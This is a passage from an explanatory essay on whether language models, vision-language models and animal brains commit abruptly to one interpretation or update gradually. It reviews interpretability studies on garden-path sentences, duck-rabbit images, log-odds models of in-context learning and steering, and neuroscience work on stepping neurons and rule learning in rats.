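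Similar behaviour in people and models doesn't show how many readings a model keeps. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, found that some models' accuracy on garden-path questions correlates highly with people's. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning was somewhat longer for garden-path sentences than for matched controls. However, it was also longer for the controls that people found harder, so the extra length may reflect difficulty rather than recovery from a wrong reading.

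### Different tools find different readings

Hanna and Mueller used standard sparse autoencoders, which analyse each position in a text separately. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that this suits language poorly because much of the hidden state at one word is predictable from the words before it. Their method splits each hidden state into a part that the context predicts and a remainder that is new.

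They tried both methods on Gemma-2-2B with sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb and "the old" are the people who crew the boat. When they grouped the words by how similar their features were, the standard autoencoders suggested the misleading structure, with "old" describing "man", while the predictable part suggested the correct one. So two researchers using different methods on the same hidden states could disagree about which interpretation the network had committed to.

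Lubana and colleagues also compared 50 garden-path sentences with 50 controls such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between subject, verb and object were nearly the same for both sets in the predictable part, but varied a lot in the standard features. The researchers take this as a sign that the predictable part captures the structure the model needs. But that part is designed to change slowly from word to word, which could also make it insensitive to the difference between the two sets. The researchers did not intervene on either part to see which one affects how Gemma continues these sentences, so neither method yet gives good evidence of which reading Gemma uses.

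### The duck and the rabbit

It is easier to make a control that contains both things with pictures than with sentences. The best-known ambiguous picture is the duck-rabbit, a drawing of a head whose beak can also be seen as a pair of ears. People typically report one animal at a time. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that take both images and text do the same, and examined what happens inside them when they do.

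They mainly tested five models from the LLaVA family, each of which joins an image encoder to a language model. Because the famous duck-rabbit drawing may have been in the models' training data, they also generated 50 new images that look like a duck at one angle and a rabbit after a quarter turn. A separate model checked that each view was recognisable. For every image they made a control in the same style with a duck and a rabbit side by side, then erased one animal or the other to make single-animal controls.

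Takatsuki and colleagues rotated each ambiguous image until the model was equally likely to begin its answer with a duck word or a rabbit word. Such a rotation existed for 40 to 44 of the 50 images, depending on the model. They asked the model to name every animal in the image, which invited it to name two. They then added up the share of the most probable continuations that named more than one animal.

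At the boundary, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model studied most closely, named both animals about 10 percent of the time, and the other four models did so between 0 and 3 percent of the time. All five named both animals at least 98 percent of the time in the side-by-side controls, so they can list two animals when there are two. Four models from outside the LLaVA family also rarely named both animals in the ambiguous images.

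A hint could also make either reading more likely. Adding "It starts with 'r'" to the prompt made "rabbit" more likely, and a small rotation or a red circle near the rabbit's mouth had a similar effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, such hints raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on ambiguous images, but only to between 0.03 and 0.05 on pictures of the other animal alone, so they mostly affected the choice between readings that the image already supported.

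An exclusive answer shows that the model's output reflects the incompatibility of the two readings, but not that the model has committed to one and dropped the other. An ideal observer who gave the duck and the rabbit 50 percent each, and was certain that the drawing showed a single animal, would also never answer "a duck and a rabbit". At the boundary, the model clearly hasn't dropped either reading, since either animal is equally likely to come first.

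### One object or two

If exclusive answers depend on the ideal observer's certainty that there is one animal, they should accompany a count of one object. Takatsuki and colleagues asked the models how many objects were in each image. All five models answered "1" for the ambiguous images (with probabilities from 0.88 to 0.99) and "2" for the side-by-side controls (0.87 to 0.99).

A picture of a raven and a bear gave more varied results. In this kind of picture, the shape of one animal forms the background of the other, so it is easier to see both animals at once.

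| Model | Ambiguous duck-rabbits: answers "1" | Ambiguous duck-rabbits: names several animals | Raven-bear: answers "1" | Raven-bear: names several animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 88% | 12% | 18% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 89% | 3% | 35% | 43% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 99% | 0% | 60% | 45% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 96% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 96% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

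The three models that were less sure of a single object often named both animals, and the other two never did. The match isn't perfect, since the Vicuna model leaned towards one object but still named both animals 45 percent of the time. The test also used only one picture and five related models with the same type of image encoder, so the pattern could be partly luck.

The researchers therefore looked for a causal link. The language model receives the image as a grid of several hundred positions, and they copied one position at a time from a side-by-side control into the run on the matching ambiguous image. They measured whether this made "2" more likely than "1" as the count, and whether it made "and" more likely than a full stop after the first animal. A few positions had both effects when copied, and most of these did not carry the duck or the rabbit reading. The information that limits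 the answer to one animal therefore seems largely separate from the information about which animal it is.

This shows that counting and exclusive reporting draw on some of the same information, but not that the count itself causes the exclusive report. A position copied from a picture of two animals may also carry other signs of a second animal, which could affect both answers independently. In Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, copying some positions changed the report but had little effect on the count, so the count can't fully explain the report in that model. Telling the models "There are two animals" also raised the share of answers naming several animals to between 37 and 56 percent in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, but had little effect on some of the others.

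### Where the choice happens

Takatsuki and colleagues measured how much each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B adds to the scores of "bird" and "rabbit" as the next word. Both scores rise sharply from around layer 20 of 32, and the two readings compete until the final output. Attention heads use different parts of the drawing, with some supporting the bird and others the rabbit. Deleting the image positions for one animal reduced the probability of that animal's word almost to zero.

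So almost every answer names one animal, while the hidden states behind it support two. Someone looking only at the answers might conclude that the model had settled on a duck, or, looking only at the hidden states, that it never settled. Both conclusions are partly right, so anyone who claims that a network commits to an explanation has to specify which part of the network and which output they mean.

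Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, tried to locate the choice in a similar model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, using a sparse autoencoder on the image encoder. Features for both readings were active in 50 of 69 ambiguous images, including all twelve duck-rabbits, although the captions for those nearly always mentioned a duck. However, Agate used a lenient threshold, counting a reading as active if its features exceeded their median level on unambiguous pictures of the opposite reading. Up to half of those unambiguous pictures could therefore pass too. The duck-rabbit result is still convincing, but the face-vase result, with both readings active in only seven of sixteen pictures, is not.

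The argument from prompts is stronger because it doesn't depend on the features. When Agate asked what was in the image, the model nearly always described ten of the pictures without choosing a reading. It called a Necker cube, which can appear as if seen from above or from below, a wireframe drawing of a cube. When Agate asked which of the two readings it was, the model chose one for all ten. Its choices for the three Necker cubes among them split about evenly over repeated trials. The image encoder never receives the prompt, so its activity was the same in both cases. The language model must therefore have made the choice, and it did so only when the question required one.

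Steering the image encoder had limited effects. Steering towards "rabbit" produced rabbit captions for two of the twelve duck-rabbits at the weakest setting and four at the strongest. For seven pictures that can be seen as either a young or an old woman, steering never produced a caption that specified her age, though it did change the descriptions of her hair and hat. Agate concludes that the bottleneck lies after the image encoder. This is tentative because the test used so few pictures and only one model, but it fits the late competition that Takatsuki and colleagues found.

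"The model commits to the duck" could therefore mean several things. It is false of the image encoder for Agate's duck-rabbits, and false of the language model's final layer for images at the boundary, where both words are still equally likely. It is nearly always true of a single written answer.

To make such a claim precise, an experimenter could delete the trace of the rabbit at each layer in turn and record where the deletion stops affecting a chosen output, such as the first animal named. The network has committed, for that output, at the first layer where deleting the rabbit makes no difference at that layer or any later one. Takatsuki and colleagues deleted image positions but didn't repeat the test layer by layer, so their results show that the rabbit matters somewhere but not how late. If deleting it at the last layer still affects the output, the network hasn't committed at all,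 and the procedure that picks a word from the probabilities makes the choice, possibly at random.

Takatsuki and colleagues also tested what happens once the input names one of the animals. They began the answer to the original duck-rabbit with "I see a rabbit", although the models initially preferred the duck. The models were still more likely to end the sentence there than to add the duck. They may have committed to the rabbit, or they may just tend to name one animal per object. Asking which way the animal is facing would help to distinguish these possibilities, because the duck and the rabbit look in opposite directions. If the duck still influences the answer, the model has committed to the word "rabbit" but not to that interpretation of the picture.

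## Telling a discrete jump from a steep but gradual change

Suppose a language model answers "duck" after each of eleven clues and "rabbit" after the twelfth. The model may have jumped from one explanation to the other, meaning that it changed without passing through lasting intermediate states. But the answer could also switch this abruptly if the belief behind it moved by the same small amount with every clue.

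A gradual change can look like a jump partly because of how people score answers. If we record only the more probable animal, a rise in one animal's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Marking each answer right or wrong can make steady progress look sudden, so the paper recommends a continuous score where possible. The probability the model gives each answer is continuous, but it can also make a steady change look sudden.

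### Why steady evidence looks sudden

Take a hypothesis with probability p and a single rival with probability 1 − p. Bayes's rule for the odds between them is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the hypothesis ÷ probability under the rival)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + weight of the evidence

If the examples are independent under each hypothesis, every example simply adds its own weight. To get back to a probability, write L for the log-odds. Since L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), it follows that

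p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

This function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0 and 1 and steepest at 0.5.

Suppose the log-odds start at −6 and each example raises them by 0.5, which means each example is about 1.65 times as likely under the hypothesis as under its rival.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
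| 12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.998 |

About three quarters of the rise happens between the eighth example and the sixteenth. The first example raises the probability by 0.002 and the twelfth raises it by 0.12, though every example adds the same amount of evidence. The same arithmetic applies during training. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a probability rose from 0.5 to 0.95 in one step as a steadily growing gap crossed a threshold.

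Strong evidence makes a gradual change even faster. If the log-odds start at −3 and a single clue adds 6, an ideal observer goes from 0.05 to 0.95 in one step. The word "was" in a garden-path sentence can be a clue of this kind. So speed can't show whether the change was a discrete jump, even when it happens within one word. A better test is whether the network can hold an intermediate belief. Given a weaker clue, a graded belief stops at, say, 0.3 until more evidence arrives, whereas a winner-take-all network can't stay at an intermediate value.

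### Evidence and steering add up

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used this arithmetic to model how language models respond to examples in a prompt. In one task, they labeled sentences from financial news "positive", "neutral" or "negative", but rotated the labels so that each one stood for a different sentiment from usual. A language model that sees enough of these examples starts to use the labels in the new way. The hypothesis that the labels have new meanings explains the examples, and it competes with the much more ordinary hypothesis that they have their usual meanings.

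In the belief dynamics model, the log-odds of the new meanings are

log-odds = b + γ × N^(1−α) + a × m

Here b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of examples and γ is the strength of the evidence. The discount α makes later examples count for less, as earlier studies of long prompts had found. If α is zero, all examples count equally, as in the table. The last term represents steering. The researchers averaged the hidden states for rotated labels, subtracted the average for standard labels, and added the resulting direction to the hidden state at one layer with strength m. In the model, steering works like a change in the prior, because it adds the same amount to the log-odds however many examples the prompt contains.

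Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the two hypotheses are equally likely:

N* = (−(b + a × m) ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ (1−α))

With the numbers from the table, N* is 12. A push that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers N* to 8. That push raises the probability by 0.38 if the prompt has eight examples, but by less than 0.02 if it has none. A steering experiment can therefore seem to have found a switch inside the network when it only added a fixed amount to the log-odds where the probability curve is steep.

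The main experiments used five sets of yes-or-no questions, each with example answers in a consistent character. Bigelow and colleagues combined 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, with 29 steering strengths, and averaged the answers over 100 random prompts for each combination. They fitted the four parameters with some steering strengths left out, then predicted behaviour at those strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.98 on average, and 0.96 on the relabelled sentiment task. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. Results were similar for two models of about the same size from other developers and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

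This fit is good evidence that examples and steering roughly add in log-odds. It is weaker evidence that the network holds a graded belief, because over the range in the table, a network that jumped from 0 to 1 at the twelfth example would still correlate at about 0.94 with the gradual probabilities. Most of these probabilities are near 0 or 1, where almost any model that crosses over at the right point fits well. The fit also uses averages, and runs that each switch abruptly at different points can average to a smooth curve.

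The additive pattern held only for moderate steering. Very strong steering moved the probabilities for yes-or-no answers back towards 0.5, even after many examples. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as the model's behaviour breaking down, so a probability of 0.5 under very strong steering shouldn't count as an intermediate belief.

### Words that arrange themselves into a grid

The belief dynamics model describes behaviour, but hidden states can also appear to change suddenly. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words from a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before, but the prompt never described the grid. After enough words, the model gave most of its probability to neighbours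 of the current word. The average hidden states for the 16 words, projected onto two dimensions, formed a recognisable grid.

To measure this change, the researchers used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

energy = Σ (distance between the hidden states of two neighbouring words)²

The sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. Suppose three words are linked in a chain, A to B to C. If their hidden states lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If B and C trade places, it is 4 + 1 = 5. Low energy means that neighbours on the graph have hidden states that are close together. Energy would also be low if all the hidden states had become the same, but the words stayed distinct in the plots, and the results were similar when the researchers controlled for the overall spread.

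Energy fell as the prompt grew, and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues suggest that the model in effect searches for a low-energy arrangement. They proved that projecting such an arrangement onto its two main dimensions produces a drawing of the graph, unless the arrangement is the trivial one.

They call the reorganisation sudden, but they also describe the representation as developing continuously. They found a kink in the accuracy curve, where a slow rise becomes a faster one. They compare it to a second-order phase transition, in which the rate of change shifts abruptly but the quantity itself does not jump. They measured the slope against the logarithm of the prompt's length. On such an axis, anything that grows by the same amount with every word looks flat at first and steep later, so the axis may account for part of the kink. They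 tentatively suggest that the kink comes when the links seen so far connect most of the words into one network.

A second experiment gives reason to doubt that the new structure replaces the old one. The researchers took the days of the week, which the model already represents as a ring in calendar order, and linked them in a different order. The new ring appeared, but only in the third and fourth main dimensions. The calendar ring remained in the first two, even once the model did well on the new task. A plot of only two dimensions would have missed one of the rings.

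Arditi argues for a simpler explanation of the grid in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, March 2026), which is that the model mostly copies. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the model predicts "bird" when it next reaches "apple". This needs two kinds of attention head (the separate units that make up an attention layer). Previous-token heads add information about each word to the word after it, and induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word earlier. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to 0.30. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left accuracy at about 0.85.

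On this account the grid is a by-product of previous-token heads. The previous word in a random walk is always a neighbour, so these heads mix each word's hidden state with those of its neighbours. Arditi took 16 random lists of numbers, added to each the average of its neighbours' lists, and got a clear grid after that single step. Without the induction heads, Llama kept the grid but lost accuracy, so the grid alone was not enough for good predictions. The account doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the prompt, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

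Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave a model text that mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, so that two explanations competed. When half the text came from each, both shapes were visible in the hidden states, in separate sets of dimensions. But the researchers averaged the hidden states over many positions, so both shapes could appear even if the model represented only one at a time. Their measure of how well the hidden states fitted the ring also doesn't support the visual impression. It should fall as the fit improves, but it rose from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 with a long one, a change within the margin of error.

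Their interventions are more convincing. Inserting a late hidden state from a grid run into a ring run transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours. The model then favoured links that had never appeared in the ring prompt, which copying from that prompt can't explain. Steering along the average difference between the two kinds of run recovered about 45 percent of the preference, while random directions of the same strength had almost no effect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies from the prompt and infers the overall structure.

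Even so, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often could not apply the structure flexibly to other tasks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) got better results on one such task by adding worked examples that paired a walk with instructions. A change of shape inside the network is therefore poor evidence that the model has adopted a new explanation.

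### Steps that come from the format of the input

A step in the hidden states sometimes comes from how the input is written. Cacioli (2026) studied this with numbers in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*. Categorical perception, which psychologists first demonstrated with speech sounds, is the tendency to tell two things apart more easily when they lie on opposite sides of a category boundary.

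Cacioli gave six language models sentences containing the numbers 4 to 20 and measured the distances between their hidden states. A purely gradual account predicts that these distances follow the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The rival account adds a fixed amount whenever one number has a single digit and the other has two:

distance = |ln x − ln y| + 1 (if the numbers of digits differ)

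The second formula fitted better in all six models, at every layer Cacioli had chosen for the main analysis. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as a typical step between neighbouring numbers. The effect was much larger at 100, where two digits become three. There was no such effect at a control boundary of 15, and a small one at 150.

The hidden states still mostly tracked size. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gradual formula alone reached a correlation of 0.92 around the boundary at 10. The states are better described as a smooth scale with an extra gap than as two separate categories.

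The gap seems to come from format more than meaning. There was no comparable gap between cold and hot temperatures, though that boundary is vague and a sharper one might produce a gap. Only two of the models could reliably sort numbers by number of digits, so the gap doesn't depend on being able to report the category. It doesn't require a change in the number of tokens either, because Llama stores both "9" and "10" as single tokens and still has the gap.

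Cacioli also pushed Llama's hidden states along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. Here too, the push had little effect where the gap between one-digit and two-digit numbers was much clearer, changing the model's confidence by only 0.018 at layer 16, compared with 0.62 at layer 5.

The gap at 100 could easily mislead someone testing for a jump between diagnoses. If they raise a patient's temperature from 98 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit and an "infection" feature jumps at 100, the cause could be the start of a fever or the number's third digit, since both appear at almost the same point. Repeating the test in Celsius, from 37 to 39, keeps the medical change and removes the extra digit.

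Steps may also come from the network itself. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), researchers gradually moved a hidden state from its value for one prompt to that for another. The output hardly changed for long stretches, then changed sharply at a boundary. Untrained networks had no such boundaries, and the boundaries became sharper with training and in larger models. But real prompts may never produce such blends of two hidden states, as with the straight-line steering that made Llama's number predictions unnaturally vague. The experiment therefore shows that a network can respond abruptly to an artificial change, but not whether accumulating evidence ever moves it across a boundary in the same way.

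### How to test for a jump

Small, separate pieces of evidence make the test easiest, because a graded belief and a switch then predict different results:

| Test | Graded belief | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the log-odds as evidence accumulates | They move a little with each piece | They stay near one level, then move to another |
| Raise the prior | The whole curve rises by the same amount | The switch comes earlier, but both levels stay the same |
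| Add evidence, then reverse it | The answer changes back at the same point | The answer changes back at a different point |

The log-odds for the plot are best calculated from the probabilities of the answer words, as ln(P("rabbit") ÷ P("duck")), rather than by asking the model how confident it is. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a biological hypothesis as experimental results came in. Each model that wrote its probability as text used fewer than 100 distinct values in about 13,000 answers, so a small step in these answers may only be rounding.

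Log-odds can mislead too. If a network always gives each of two answers a probability of at least 2 percent, its log-odds stay between about -3.9 and 3.9, and a straight line that flattens at both ends looks somewhat like a step. The number of measurements in the middle therefore matters more than the shape of the whole curve. Igoe and colleagues also found that models overreact, changing their probabilities more than the results justify. If each example in the earlier table added 1 instead of 0.5, the probability would go from 0.12 to 0.88 in four examples instead of eight, but there would still be no jump.

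An experimenter can raise the prior by steering, or by mentioning beforehand that the hypothesis is common. The size of the shift matters less than whether it is the same everywhere. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models combine their initial leanings with an answer that a tool or user proposes. Bayes's rule gives the prior log-odds a weight of 1, but nine models weighted them between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic questions. With a weight of 0.4, the belief would be badly calibrated but still graded. A prior of −6 would act like −2.4, and the crossover in the table would come at the fifth example instead of the twelfth.

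Reversing the evidence works best when the hidden cause can't change, as with last night's rain, because an ideal observer's belief then doesn't depend on the order of the clues. A switch would behave like the competing rain and sprinkler units with inhibition of 2.5, where the rain unit took over only when its input rose above 0.9, then kept its lead until its input fell below 0.144. Between those values, the winner depends on which hypothesis was ahead before.

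Order effects alone do not show that a network has made a discrete jump, because language models show them for other reasons. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes's rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), the same observations in different orders could leave a language model with different predictions, whereas a standard statistical method always ended in the same state. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that in simulated trials the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, but a network that had committed early should hold on to its first verdict. The sign of a jump is therefore resistance followed by an abrupt change, at a point that depends on which direction the evidence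 is shifting.

The last step is to fit a graded model and a switching model to some of the runs and compare their errors on the rest. The graded model can be Bigelow and colleagues' equation. The switching model needs a low level, a high level and a rule for when the change happens. Kowalyshyn and colleagues compared two models of their graph task, but both were gradual, so their comparison doesn't test for a jump. The comparison should use single runs and concentrate on the middle of the range, where the graded and switching models disagree most. If the two models still predict equally well, the pieces of evidence are probably too strong, and the experimenter should split them into weaker ones and run the test again.

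## Testing for steps one trial at a time, with evidence from brains

Averaging over trials can make sudden switches look gradual. Suppose we record ten trials of ten seconds each, and in every trial a "rain" signal jumps from 0 to 1. The jump comes at 0.5 seconds in one trial, 1.5 seconds in another, and so on up to 9.5 seconds. The average then climbs by 0.1 per second. With more trials it would be a smooth ramp, although the signal never had a value between 0 and 1 in any trial.

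The spread across trials separates this case from one in which every trial rises steadily. If a share p of the trials has already switched, the variance across trials is p × (1 − p):

| Seconds | Average | Variance if each trial switches | Variance if all trials ramp together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

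The variance of a signal between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, which it reaches only when half the values are 0 and half are 1. Real ramps differ from one another, and if their values at the midpoint were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance would be 0.08. But if each ramp lasted only one second and began at a random moment, the variance would be about 0.23, because in most trials the ramp would be either finished or not yet started. So a high variance rules out slow ramps but not short ones.

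Noise makes the test harder in brains. Neurons send brief pulses called spikes at irregular intervals, and in the usual (Poisson) model the variance of a spike count equals its mean. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes per second before a switch and 30 after it, and its spikes are counted in 50-millisecond windows. When half the trials have switched, the mean count is 1, so noise alone gives a variance of 1, and switching raises it only to 1.25. Detecting that difference takes many trials and a good model of the noise.

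### The dispute over parietal neurons

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is a region of the monkey brain involved in directing the eyes. While a macaque decides which way a cloud of dots is moving, the average firing rate of many LIP neurons ramps up or down. Neuroscientists widely took this ramp to be the accumulation of evidence itself.

In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (2015), Latimer, Yates and colleagues tested this on 40 neurons. The macaques watched the dots, waited half a second after the motion ended, and then looked at one of two targets to report the direction of motion. The researchers fitted two models to each neuron's spikes, without using the monkeys' choices. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts with random fluctuations, at a speed that depends on the strength of the motion, until it reaches an upper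 limit. In the stepping model, the firing rate stays at a starting level and then jumps to a high or low one at a random time.

The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better than the ramping model did. Both models predicted the average firing rates fairly well (R² of 0.94 for steps and 0.78 for ramps), as expected from the averaging problem. They differed more clearly in predicting the variance across trials. The stepping model had an R² of 0.40 (uncertainty range 0.09 to 0.45), while the ramping model had an R² of −0.49, which is worse than predicting a constant. The inferred steps also predicted the monkeys' choices better than spike counts did.

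When Latimer and colleagues lined up the trials at the inferred steps, the firing rate looked flat before and after. This is weak evidence of stepping, because lining up noisy trials at their largest change tends to produce a step whatever the neuron did. They acknowledge that this result doesn't rule out ramping, and base their argument on the comparison between models.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, argued that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could place its step anywhere in the trial, while the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. They estimated from the monkey's accuracy that it used 70 to 310 milliseconds of the motion, in trials that showed 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. If the monkey began using the motion at a different moment in each trial, a short ramp would look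 much like a step, as in the example of the one-second ramps.

They also pointed to an earlier experiment in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each favouring one target to a known degree. LIP neurons changed their firing by a graded amount after each shape. If every neuron stepped only once, later shapes should have had less effect, since more of the neurons would already have stepped, but the effect did not shrink. This seems the better of the two arguments because it doesn't depend on which version of the ramping model one fits.

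Latimer and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016) that these points did not affect their finding that steps described most of the neurons better than the standard ramping model did. That is true, but it is a narrower claim than saying that the neurons step.

*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski et al., 2019) then improved both models. With more realistic spiking noise, the stepping model still fit more neurons better. But once the ramp could start from a baseline above zero and flatten at high rates, the ramping model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. For many neurons, though, the fitted ramp varied so much at random that it was hardly gradual. Such a ramp can jump between levels almost instantly, as a step does, so the two models had partly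 converged.

Even a clear result for single neurons would not settle what happens in the brain area as a whole. If 100 neurons each step once, at unrelated moments, the share that has stepped by the midpoint of a trial will usually be between 0.4 and 0.6. The population then ramps on every trial, although no single neuron does. If the neurons all step together, the population jumps. Latimer and colleagues raised this issue themselves, and only simultaneous recordings can resolve it. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) explains that such recordings are difficult in LIP because neurons that respond to the same target are scattered. In *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) compare the old approach of recording one neuron at a time to watching one bird to find out how a flock turns. They report that a newer study,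 which recorded hundreds of macaque neurons at once, supports gradual, noisy accumulation.

### When a rat makes up its mind

Gradual accumulation of evidence can still end in an abrupt commitment. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, looked for such a commitment in 12 rats. Each rat kept its nose in a port while loudspeakers on its left and right played clicks for 0.2 to 1 second. The rat got water if it then turned towards the side with more clicks. Each probe in the frontal cortex and striatum recorded about 300 neurons.

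The researchers summarised the neurons' joint activity as a point z that moves over time:

change in z = F(z, clicks) + noise

Setting the clicks to zero in F gives the brain's own dynamics, and subtracting those dynamics from F gives the effect of a click. The random gaps between clicks make it possible to estimate both. Luo and colleagues trained a neural network to find F from the spikes, and two dimensions were enough for z. Early in a trial, the clicks drove most of the movement of z. Later, the clicks had little influence, and z moved in a different direction, driven mostly by the brain's own dynamics.

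The researchers built a simpler model to date the change in each trial. In this model, evidence adds up until it reaches a limit, at which point the total freezes and every neuron switches to a new way of encoding it. They could detect this moment in 35 percent of trials. Its timing varied a lot, and it sometimes came a second or more before the rat moved, so it wasn't just the start of the movement.

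If the estimated moment marks commitment, later clicks should not affect the choice. Luo and colleagues found that the influence of the clicks dropped abruptly to about zero after that moment. When they lined up the trials at the start of the clicks instead, the influence changed smoothly.

This is unusually direct evidence of commitment as the fourth check defines it, since support for the other side no longer has any effect. However, the test used only 9,397 of 55,057 trials, those where the estimated moment fell well inside the period of clicks. The researchers also fitted their model partly to the rats' choices and used the clicks to help date the commitment, so the neural estimate is not fully independent of the behaviour it predicts. Disturbing the activity shortly before and after the estimated moment would be a stronger test.

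The model may also explain why the LIP dispute was hard to resolve. A neuron that encodes the evidence equally strongly before and after commitment will ramp, while one that takes part mainly after commitment will appear to step. The rats had both kinds, so asking whether neurons ramp or step may have been the wrong question, at least in these regions.

Similar evidence suggests that the timing of such changes depends on the decision. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (2022) describes monkeys that compared two vibrations. On harder comparisons, groups of neurons in motor and premotor cortex took longer to enter a new state, but neurons in the area that processes touch did not.

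### When a rat finds the rule

Working out the rule behind a series of rewards is closer to abduction than judging which side had more clicks. The rule would explain why some choices were rewarded and others weren't, whereas the click judgment explains almost nothing. A rat discovers a given rule only once, so averaging across trials is useless for studying the discovery.

Durstewitz, Vittoz and colleagues (2010), in *Abrupt transitions between prefrontal neural ensemble states accompany behavioral transitions*, recorded groups of neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats that had to abandon a familiar rule and find a new one. They tracked the neurons' joint activity trial by trial and found clearly different, lasting patterns for the two rules. The activity often switched abruptly from one pattern to the other, close in time to a jump in the rat's performance.

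Some methods for finding such changes are biased towards steps. A hidden Markov model, for example, assumes a few discrete states, so it can describe a slow drift only as a series of switches. *Abrupt changes in the patterns and complexity of anterior cingulate cortex activity* (2013) addresses this concern by citing several other techniques that have found abrupt transitions in the same part of the brain. But *Detecting Multiple Change Points Using Adaptive Regression Splines* (2018), which reanalysed part of the 2010 data, notes that those data may contain steady trends that a pure step model leaves out. A single step fitted to a steady rise will land somewhere near the middle of it.

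Another difficulty is that prefrontal activity changes abruptly for many reasons. The 2013 paper lists transitions when rats reached a food cup and when they moved to a different place. A rat that has just found the rule also behaves differently and gets more rewards, and either could change the activity without any new hypothesis.

Activity that precedes the change in behaviour is therefore more informative. Maggi, Peyrache and Humphries (2018), in *An ensemble code in medial prefrontal cortex links prior events to outcomes*, studied rats learning rules in a Y-shaped maze. A similar pattern of prefrontal activity returned after rewarded choices, but it returned reliably only just before the rat's performance jumped, and it faded soon afterwards. So the jump seems to have had some preparation that did not show in the rat's behaviour.

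*Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (Bähner, Popov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing hypotheses being tested. Rats chose between two levers, with a light and a sound as possible clues, and had to find which of eight rules, such as "follow the light" or "alternate between the levers", earned the reward. Performance typically rose in a single trial. Before that, the rats tried simple strategies one after another, typically seven of the eight, and kept to each for about 14 trials on average. Their heads turned abruptly towards the relevant clue when a new strategy began. Rats did the same when the rewards were random and no strategy could work.

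An ideal observer who knew the eight rules could rule out about half of them on every trial and would need only three or four trials. Staying with one strategy for 14 trials looks more like the counter in Ray and Garcez's network, which tries hypotheses in turn, than like a graded belief over all eight. But the evidence is mostly behavioural, and a rat could follow one strategy while giving weight to several. The method also failed to assign about 36 percent of trials to any strategy. Bähner and colleagues decoded information about the strategies from prefrontal activity, using recordings of neurons in rats and magnetic brain signals in people. Ruling out a graded belief would require showing that this activity contains no information about the strategies the animal isn't using.

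### Sudden recognition

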